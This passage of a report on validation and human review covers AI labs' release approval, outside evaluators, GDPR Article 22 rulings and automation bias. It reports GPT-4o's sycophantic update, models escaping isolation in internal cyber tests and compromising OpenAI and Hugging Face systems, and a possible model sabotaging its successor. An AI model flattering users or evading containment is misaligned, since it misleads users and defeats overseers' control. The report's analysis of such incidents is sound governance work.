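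An AI model is therefore a reasonable second validator for anything it can check against outside evidence, such as an income field it can rebuild from the original application forms. Using it as the only validator of a high-materiality model would be unwise, as would counting ten runs of the same AI model as ten independent opinions.

### When a second checker is worth the cost

Suppose the lender's first officer reads all 50,000 refusals and corrects 1,400 of the 2,000 wrong ones. A second officer who reads the other 48,600 files at ten minutes each needs 8,100 hours. They find 210 more wrong refusals if r = 0.5, at about 39 hours each, or 420 if r = 0, at about 19 hours each. An applicant who would otherwise lose a home might think 39 hours worthwhile, but a lender counting only its lost profit probably would not.

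The second officer can find more errors per hour by choosing which files to read. If half of the remaining errors are among the 5,000 refused applicants with irregular incomes, reading only those files takes at most 833 hours and finds about 105 errors, or roughly one every eight hours.

The lender could also give the first officer twice as long. Lijo assumes that an officer has the same chance of finding each remaining error in every further minute. On that assumption, an officer who misses 30% of errors after ten minutes misses 9% after twenty. Two officers whose misses are unrelated would also miss 9%, and two with r = 0.5 would miss more. Real officers will do less well with the extra time, because it doesn't correct a false belief. A second person therefore helps more when the first may have misunderstood something than when the first was in a hurry.

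Applying the 0.54 from Dutch mammography to model validation would be a mistake, because nobody can count the faults that both validator and developer missed. Validators can collect their own data, whereas a second radiologist looks at the same image as the first, so validators' misses might overlap less with developers'. But validators also learn about the model from its developer, as the Sydney nurses learned about a dose from each other, and this could increase the overlap. The practice on those wards still suggests that a written rule requiring independence may change very little.

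Planted faults can be used to test one validator's rigour, and also to measure how much two validators' misses overlap. Suppose the lender plants 20 realistic faults in a copy of version 8, two validators examine it separately, and each misses six. If their misses are unrelated, they should have about two in common. If they have four in common, r is about 0.5. Twenty faults give only a rough estimate, but the lender could repeat the exercise with each major version and pool the results.

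## How AI laboratories approve their own releases

A lender that builds a chatbot on a general-purpose AI model can test the chatbot on its own customers' questions, but it relies on the laboratory that made the model to find out most of what the model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each build frontier models (the most capable of their time), test them for severe risks and decide when to release them, so the developer, the validator and the approver usually all work for the same company. Their safety frameworks set out how they divide this work. The frameworks mainly cover catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and say much less about everyday faults.

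### Who decides at each company

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether release or further development can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who should have no financial interest in the company.

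The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how dangerous competitors' models already are. Extra approval is useful here because any laboratory can excuse a risky release by pointing to another laboratory's.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. It publishes a separate risk analysis for a model released between reports only if it judges that model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

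The policy's approval gate used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, release mainly requires two executives to find the argument for it good enough.

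OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy the model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2025) added in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

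Google DeepMind uses a safety case, a checkable argument that it has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind (2025) said that a model would go to general release only if "the appropriate corporate governance body" approved the safety case. Google (2026) names a forum called Launch Review as the body that approves model releases. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

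| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | A regular report, or a model judged significantly more capable or risky | A potentially frontier model | A new frontier model's first outside release, or a materially more capable version |
| Who runs the tests | Its own experts, with some outside testing | Its own teams, with some outside testing | Its own teams, who must make the safety case |
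| Who reviews the findings | Colleagues, and sometimes outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | A corporate governance body |
| Who else can block | Board and Trust, if the case depends on competitors' risks | Board committee can delay | No outside body has a stated veto |

### How separate the reviewers are

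Anthropic's policy sets strict independence rules for outside reviewers. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals must have no close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose success does not depend entirely on continued work with companies like itself. The policy has no similar rules for the internal experts who write the Risk Report, and it does not require them to report to someone outside model development.

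Laboratories commonly pay staff partly in shares, so an internal reviewer who delays an important model may reduce the value of their own shares. A separate reporting line would not change this. Paying reviewers only in cash would help, though a laboratory might then struggle to recruit them.

The approvers can be close to development too. According to AI Productivity, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. A chief science officer has the competence to question a model's developers but also has a large stake in their success. The officer also receives staff reports of breaches of the policy. Staff can instead go to an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer also go to a board member.

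OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group draws on several departments, which should make it less attached to any one project. But it only advises leadership, so its influence depends on how often leadership follows advice that would delay a release. OpenAI publishes its safety findings with each frontier model, but these could be favourable even if some members of the group had objected, so they are a poor guide to how much the group disagreed.

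Anthropic provides more channels for dissent. The internal criticism goes to the board and the Trust along with the report, at least 200 employees see the report without redactions, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. It does not promise to publish the internal criticism.

Time has been a problem even for Anthropic's own testers. The company found that testing every three months pushed teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) also reports that, in the policy's first year, it finished one round of evaluations three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The second lapse matters more because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

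### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's reviewers knew before the release. Although this is the company's own account, much of it is credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI.

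OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

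The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured problems such as deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI measured the results partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used to train the update. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to get good ratings, even if it won approval by flattery. The loan developer has the same problem when testing a model on the same faulty income data used to train it.

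The expert testers noticed something that the measurements had missed, although OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers, so they were not especially independent of the builders. None explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on their impressions alone but launched it because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

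The decision to release the update was less careless than it sounds in hindsight. Testers probably have vague misgivings about many good updates, and rejecting every such update would leave few to release. Still, a short delay would have been better, because OpenAI could probably have turned the testers' unease into a specific test within days. It had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers studying related problems.

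Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trial looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes give testers' doubts more weight, but they don't make the approver more independent. OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch but didn't say who would decide.

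OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", and the frameworks for catastrophic risk probably would not have stopped it. A laboratory also needs an approval gate for ordinary changes to a model that many people use for personal advice.

### Models used only inside the company

A laboratory can use a model for months before releasing it, for instance to write code or do research. If its approval gate applies only to public release, the laboratory may be using the model for this work without anyone's approval.

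In 2026, OpenAI ran some of its models with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests so that it could measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent this harm, because it happened during testing.

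In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident as a sign of growing risk, along with early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and had begun preparing a new version of its framework.

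The existing framework requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest risk level, "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach that level. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Of the three companies' rules for internal use, this one is the closest to an approval gate, though it doesn't cover smaller rollouts.

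Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if it judges that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than models it has already covered. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this test. The company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of making that judgment, by which time the model may have been in use for weeks. In later reports, it must examine whether such decisions still look reasonable. These reporting rules make the company answer for its decisions, but they don't require anyone to check a model before it is used. The Responsible Scaling Officer does approve "relevant" deployment decisions, and also makes judgment calls about interpreting the policy.

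All these rules depend on knowing how capable a model is, so a laboratory has to test it before staff start using it widely. A simpler rule would require a short assessment before any new model gets access to the company's code or computers.

### What outside evaluators can see

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside evaluators can check the developer's tests, run tests of their own design, or provide expertise the developer lacks. Tests of their own design provide the most independence because they are not based on the developer's methods. Providing expertise is closer to ordinary contract work. The forum expects developers to decide when to bring evaluators in and how deeply to involve them, and to give them only the information necessary.

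Outside testers have often had little time. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also warned that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself. OpenAI arranged a broader set of outside tests for GPT-5, covering deception, hacking and other risks.

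Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses some of the worst risks. A model used internally could sabotage its successor. Much of the danger also depends on how the company monitors and responds, which a tester cannot learn from the model alone.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) takes a broader approach by assessing companies. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. They also decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of release dates.

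According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders of frontier AI companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour:

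| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Pay | None from OpenAI, which covers computing costs |
| Staff | OpenAI approves each person |
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Internal-only models | Transluce may not publish results |
| Full findings | Go to the board's Safety and Security Committee |

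Transluce refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI still controls access, and Transluce hopes for a larger assessment in 2027. The most useful safeguard is that Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because the public has no other way to examine those models. The board committee will see those results and, unlike Transluce, can delay a release.

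According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people and four months for the pilot. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds the access well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator has a conflict of interest if the company it evaluates might buy it, although Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence.

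Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its employees (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Developers may well mention a doubt to a colleague long before they put it in a document. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

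Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a Risk Report covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up AI research and the public version omits important information. The Trust approves the reviewers, who see an almost unredacted report and may publish their criticism. However, they can receive the report after the executives have made their decision. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

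### The White House accord and Amodei's proposals

Outside auditing remains voluntary, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September. OpenAI presents its four evaluators as part of meeting its commitments under the accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible.

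The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may first have to audit controls for which no agreed minimum exists. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which creates the usual risk of leniency. An auditor could confirm that a safety team exists and meets without finding out whether it has ever delayed a model. Anthropic already commissions a similarly limited outside review about once a year, which examines whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were sound.

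Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The company put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. That wait covers internal use, which a release gate does not cover, and gives testers time before the model helps build its successor. But Anthropic's management imposed all these delays and can presumably lift them.

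Amodei's proposals for legislation would take some of this control away from the companies. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one, and government power to block risky training even if the company's executives want to continue.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. The worry is reasonable, because a large laboratory can pay for evaluators and withstand a 90-day wait more easily than a start-up can, and it will probably have more say in how officials write the standards. Exempting smaller developers would remove much of the disadvantage to start-ups, and Anthropic recommends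 sparing them unnecessary burdens.

The laboratories' influence over the standards is harder to avoid because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously, and those that can need the laboratories' cooperation. A government could reduce that dependence by choosing the evaluators itself, paying them from a levy on the laboratories and guaranteeing their access by law. Leaving approval entirely to the laboratories would give them even more control than they would gain through the capture Sacks fears.

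## When a human review counts as a real review

After the lender's model passes the promotion gate, case review must catch the 2,000 wrong refusals the model still makes each year. A loan officer opens each refusal and clicks "confirm" or "change". Whether that click counts as a review depends on what the officer could do before clicking.

### Four conditions

A real review needs a reviewer with the authority to change the result, the competence to judge it, information beyond the system's own output, and enough time.

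For example, a model might treat an applicant's monthly income of $3,000 as yearly income and refuse the loan. An officer who meets all four conditions would open the payslip, see the mistake and grant the loan.

Without authority to change the refusal, an officer who sees the mistake can only add a comment that nobody reads before the refusal goes out. Officers can also lose authority informally. If a manager questions anyone who changes more than 1% of refusals, officers will confirm doubtful ones. Since 4% of refusals are wrong, an officer who corrected every error would reach four times the manager's limit.

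An officer without competence may look at the payslip and still confirm the refusal, because the payslip and the model's income field both show 3,000 and nobody has told the officer that the field should hold a yearly figure.

Missing information is easier to overlook as a flaw in a review because the officer may still be conscientious. Suppose the model has the applicant's income wrong, and the screen shows only a score of 540, a required score of 620 and the reason "insufficient income: $3,000 a year". The officer thinks for ten minutes and correctly concludes that nobody on that income could repay the loan. The officer has checked only that the model's conclusion follows from the wrong income, not whether the income is right.

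Time fails in a simpler way. The payslip is on page nine of the file, and the officer has 30 seconds.

Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing another. Meeting all four doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch an error, since experiments show that even well-placed reviewers can defer to a system.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

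Human review therefore has two legal roles, as LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains for the similar British rules. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and data protection law may also require it. The first role gives organisations a reason to exaggerate how much humans are involved, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article's restrictions. European regulators' guidelines try to prevent this. According to Metikoš's *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the guidelines rule out symbolic intervention and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

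In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related way around Article 22. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 by saying that it decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

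The ruling depended on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The ruling did not set a threshold, and a percentage would be a poor test by itself. At our lender, 96% of the model's refusals are right, so a perfect officer would confirm 48,000 of 50,000 refusals. An officer who confirmed every refusal would agree with the model only 2,000 more times. A court would need to look at how the officers work to tell a good review from a rubber stamp.

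Article 22 remains in force. The European Commission has proposed restructuring it, in a separate package from the amendments that postponed parts of the AI Act. A March draft from the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

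### The Uber and Ola drivers

Uber's software flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and the company closed their accounts. Uber said a specialist team investigated such flags and two members had to agree before it closed an account. The first court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted the drivers or let them respond (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*). They found the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), barristers' chambers that include an adviser to the drivers' lawyer. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed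 that driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible.

Uber described the same two-person procedure for everyone, so the interview made the difference. It could have produced an innocent explanation that the software could not have detected. An interview is better evidence of a real review than two signatures from colleagues looking at the same fraud flag, though it isn't proof, because the interviewer may have already decided.

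In a linked case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the court required human monitoring to be more than a token act. It also ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge its decisions, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. But the judges limited this right to solely automated decisions, so a company that persuades a court that its token review is real also avoids having to explain its decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision.

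Uber was slow to comply with the ruling in its case. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 for failing to explain its decisions to two of the drivers, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, by the drivers' union ADCU.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention" in deactivating accounts, including temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber plans to appeal. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that such suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. If the decision stands, companies will find it harder to act automatically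 and review later, because a suspended driver loses income immediately.

Another case could extend Article 22 to much faster decisions. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber breaks the article by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically. Grab left humans out of trip allocation on the ground that a poor allocation does little harm. If the claim succeeds, a company in the EU could hardly do the same.

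### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. *Data protection and privacy*, Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, but the new article does not list what makes it meaningful. In the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

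These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (DLA Piper, *Commencement of the data protection provisions*, 2026). The general ban now applies only to significant decisions that use specially protected data (Freshfields, *UK data reforms unpacked*). Organisations can automate most other decisions if they let people make representations, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the result (Pinsent Masons). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). A British lender could therefore stop reviewing every refusal and have its officers review only those that applicants dispute.

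After speaking to 30 employers, the ICO concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement. The ICO consulted on new guidance in the spring, and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says a statutory code will follow.

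The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations are more specific. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions on matters such as lending, housing and employment. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. California's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy statute, so many loan decisions may fall outside the rules.

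### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027.

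Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy if nobody checks whether it changes what they do. Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a lender could train its loan officers on the bias every year without learning whether they catch more wrongly refused loans.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most serious uses, if they consider it disproportionate. Two people looking at the same blurred image may also make the same mistake, as the Dutch mammogram readers often did, so it might be better for the second person to check other evidence,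 such as whether the suspect was in another city that day.

The legal tests overlap considerably with the four conditions:

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Other information | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidelines | Yes | Yes | All relevant data | None |
| UK 2025 Act | Implied by "meaningful" | Implied | Implied | None |
| California regulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
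| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Not explicit | None |

The rules require a reviewer to have authority, competence and information, but a reviewer cannot use any of these without enough time. The rules set no minimum review time, since one minimum could hardly suit both a parking fine and a cancer scan. The lender therefore has to work out for itself how much time a review needs.

### The lender's time budget

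Suppose the lender has five reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year left for reading files after holidays, training and meetings. Together they have 7,500 hours, or 450,000 minutes, which is nine minutes for each of the 50,000 refusals.

| Refusals a year | Time for each, with five reviewers | Reviewers needed for nine minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 9 minutes | 5 |
| 100,000 | 4.5 minutes | 10 |
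| 250,000 | 1.8 minutes | 25 |
| 500,000 | 54 seconds | 50 |

Review time can decline too gradually for anyone to notice. If refusals grow by 20% a year and the team stays the same size, nine minutes per refusal falls to about 4.3 after four years. A person still reviews every refusal, as the policy requires, but the reviews have become worse without anyone deciding that they should.

Gathering information also uses up the time available for review. If officers phone one applicant in ten and each call takes 20 minutes, the calls use 100,000 minutes and leave seven minutes to read each file. Difficult cases need more time than average. Officers could spend seven minutes on each of 45,000 simple files and still have 27 minutes for each of 5,000 applicants with irregular incomes.

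The lender should first measure how long a proper review takes, for instance by timing officers on files with known errors. If it takes 15 minutes, five people can properly review only 30,000 refusals. The lender can hire more reviewers, or select 30,000 files and treat the other 20,000 refusals as automated decisions, with the legal duties that follow. If it spreads the same hours over all 50,000, it could advertise that a person reviews every refusal, but none of them might get a proper review.

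### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica reported that the US health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to flag claims for tests and procedures it would not pay for given the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, while our lender's officers would need 7,500 hours to review 50,000 files.

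Cigna called the report misleading. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures. It also said that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment, though a patient whose claim was denied could still have to pay the bill.

A doctor cannot open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's signature adds no medical judgment, however good the software is. Software can match billing codes reliably, and a doctor who spent nine minutes on each mismatch might change very few of them. In that case Cigna could defend the process as an automated one, with testing of the rules and an easy appeal. But ProPublica reported that many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

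Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their proposed class action proceed. The judge considered whether the patients had alleged enough to continue, and did not decide whether Cigna's reviews were adequate.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when organisations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

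1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors.
2. Research suggests that people generally cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight nonetheless makes faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer, and the people who chose the algorithm escape it.

According to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament on the 2025 data bill, the Department for Work and Pensions cites human involvement as a key safeguard when it uses automation to detect benefit fraud. If its reviewers catch few errors, officials have justified the system with a protection that claimants don't really have.

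The second step is the most open to dispute, because reviewers' ability varies with their task and conditions. An officer may do well with a payslip and nine minutes but fail with only a score and 30 seconds. Green's evidence is therefore stronger support for distrusting untested oversight than for concluding that oversight cannot work.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. The lender could do something similar by planting errors in 200 old files and measuring how many its officers catch before the approver counts their review as a safeguard. This would take little time compared with 7,500 hours of review a year. Officers may catch more errors than usual if they know about the test, so the lender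 should mix the files into their ordinary work.

Johann Laux assumes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that human overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutional safeguards to check them too. At the lender, this could mean rotating officers and having someone outside the lending department recheck a sample of confirmed refusals. These checks would help with carelessness and pressure from managers, but they would not fix a file that is missing a payslip.

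Others defend human review despite its weaknesses. The evidence to Parliament describes a human in the loop as "not a panacea" but a working safety net, and opposes letting computers make significant decisions alone. A person who has lost a benefit or a loan also has an interest in responding to the decision, even if most reviews change nothing.

Contesting a decision can also improve the review, because the applicant brings information. Suppose the officers' routine reviews catch only 10% of the 2,000 wrong refusals, or 200 a year, and take 37.5 hours for each one caught. Now suppose 3,000 applicants object, and the model was wrong about 1,000 of them. If officers spend 40 minutes on each objection, with the applicant's documents to consult, they need 2,000 hours. If they correct 80% of the errors, that is 800 wrong refusals corrected, at 2.5 hours each.

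The other 1,000 wrongly refused applicants never object, perhaps because they don't understand the refusal or assume the computer is right. So the lender should still search for errors among applicants who don't object, and the approver should judge each new version by how many people it would wrongly refuse if nobody objected.

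## Automation bias in controlled experiments

A loan officer with the authority, competence, information and time to review a refusal properly can still confirm a wrong one because the model recommended it. Researchers study this automation bias by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

### What counts as automation bias

A commission error happens when someone follows wrong advice. At the lender, the model misreads an income and refuses the loan, and the officer confirms the refusal even though the correct payslip is on the screen. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the lender's software also marks suspicious documents, an officer who sees no mark may not notice that the name on the payslip differs from the one on the application.

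Other behaviour can look similar or get mixed up with it:

- *Justified reliance*: The payslip is missing, and the officer knows that 96% of the model's refusals are right. Confirming is sensible, even though it will sometimes be a mistake.
- *Inattention*: The officer is tired and would have overlooked the payslip without any model.
- *Algorithm aversion*: The officer distrusts the model and overturns a correct refusal.

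Someone who sees an officer confirm one wrong refusal cannot tell whether the cause was inattention or automation bias, because that depends on what the officer would have done without the model.

### How experiments measure it

An experiment on automation bias needs a comparison group that judges the same cases without advice. Suppose a model gives wrong advice on 100 applications. Officers who don't see the advice decide 20 of them incorrectly, and officers who see it decide 50 incorrectly. The advice caused 30 of the second group's 50 mistakes. Without the first group, a researcher might attribute all 50 to automation bias.

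Researchers also need to plant errors. If a model is wrong in 4% of cases, an officer has to read about 300 files to encounter 12 errors, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes a file. Planting 12 errors among 40 files cuts this to less than seven hours, and the researchers know the right answers in advance. However, this raises the error rate to 30%, far above what most reviewers face at work.

Some experiments compare each person's judgements with and without AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates shown. The experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. The AI system still improved the experts'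 overall performance.

When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

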